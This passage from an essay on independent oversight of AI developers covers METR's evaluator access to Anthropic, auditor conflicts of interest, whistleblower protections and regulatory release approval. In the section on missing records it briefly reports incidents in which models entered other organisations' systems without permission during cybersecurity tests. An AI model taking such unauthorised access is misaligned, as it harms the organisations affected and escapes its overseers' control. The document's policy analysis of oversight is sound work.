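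The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. It also relied on repeat measurements, which can be taken at a chimney the next day. There is no similarly quick way to recheck whether a model is misaligned, so a lenient AI auditor would be harder to expose than a lenient pollution auditor. This strengthens the case for removing the incentive to be lenient.

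Anthropic accepts part of this argument in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. It wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess. By then it had begun to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture partners with Anthropic to bring its Claude models to corporate customers. A regulator applying the rules for financial auditors would probably want to examine that relationship, though it does not make Accenture's work unreliable.

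The terms for METR are much stronger than those of the October review. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

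A month before those terms appeared, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges points out that a financial auditor with comparable ties might have to withdraw.

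Some of this criticism still holds, because Anthropic selected METR and can end the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's access to that of examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right to access that the bank cannot revoke. However, METR has historically declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and its willingness to call Anthropic's report inadequate suggests that it is not captive to the company.

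American financial auditing offers a partial solution. Listed companies pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors appoints them, the law restricts what other services they may sell to the client, and a separate body inspects their work. The board committees in the White House accord could choose AI auditors similarly. But no body yet inspects AI auditors, and there are so few qualified people that strict rules on social ties might disqualify many of the best candidates.

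### Missing records and whistleblowers

Preparing material for outside reviewers can help a company find records it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of records, which staff noticed in August while assembling material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident.

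The company then scanned roughly 481 million records. The first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer examination, and the company found no other case as serious. Without METR's request, the fourth incident might have stayed hidden for longer. But the discovery also depended on staff being willing to collect everything and report what they found. An auditor who receives only a selection of the records may be unable to tell what is missing.

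If a request has disappeared from a review log, outside reviewers may find out why most quickly from an engineer who worked on it. That engineer needs protection from being fired for talking to them.

California's act protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act.

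The second ground is especially useful for reporting bypassed reviews. If a company's published framework promises a review and managers skip it, the company has violated the act, so the employee does not have to prove that the model was dangerous. The employee cannot report a skipped review on this ground if the framework never promised one, which is another reason the framework's wording matters.

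Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses of wrongdoing. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

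The act may not cover a product manager who happens to see a falsified test result, although California's general whistleblower law may still help. It does not protect disclosures to a journalist or directly to an outside auditor, and its protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk does not extend to harms like sycophancy. Whether it would protect someone in the position of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 depends on the person's duties, what they disclosed and to whom.

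The EU law that protects whistleblowers has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It also allows disclosure to the public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act. Signatories of the EU code must remind staff every year of the company's whistleblower policy.

### Whether outsiders should have a say in release

The best reason to give outsiders a say is that a company's mistakes can also harm people outside it. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals, most victims will have had no contract with its developer and no influence over its release. An outside decision-maker loses no revenue by blocking a release. A rule that applies to every developer also removes the common excuse that a rival would release a similar model anyway. Governments already require approval for new medicines and aircraft for much the same reasons.

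Before the Boeing 737 MAX entered service, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. It did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in two later crashes, which killed 346 people. A regulator's power to approve is of limited use if it has to rely on the company for its evidence. Medicine regulators are instead criticised for being slow, since patients can die while a useful drug waits for approval, and nobody holds a hearing about those deaths. Delaying a security model that finds software flaws could similarly harm the organisations waiting to use it.

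A drug stays the same after approval, but developers change AI models constantly. A regulator would therefore have to decide which changes need a new approval, as companies must for their own release gates.

Auditors are poorly placed to hold a veto over releases. An auditor that had approved a release would have a reason to defend that decision later, when its job was to examine it critically. Companies would also look for the most lenient auditor. It makes more sense to give auditors strong rights to see evidence and publish their conclusions. A company could then promise to wait for the auditor's report before launching, without needing the auditor's approval.

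The argument for a regulator is better, because a regulator answers to the public and can impose the same rule on every developer. In the United States, regulators have no such power over frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes a June order that lets developers give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable systems, but does not let the government approve or block a launch. The agencies may learn that a model is dangerous and be able to do little except ask the company to wait.

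A regulator could instead be allowed to delay a release for a limited time when specified evidence is missing or an auditor reports a serious unresolved risk. Most launches would not need permission, and the regulator would have to justify stopping one. It would still need staff who could judge the evidence within days, and few governments have enough of them. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is easier to use because the Commission can wait for evidence of harm, but a withdrawal does little once people have downloaded a model's parameters.
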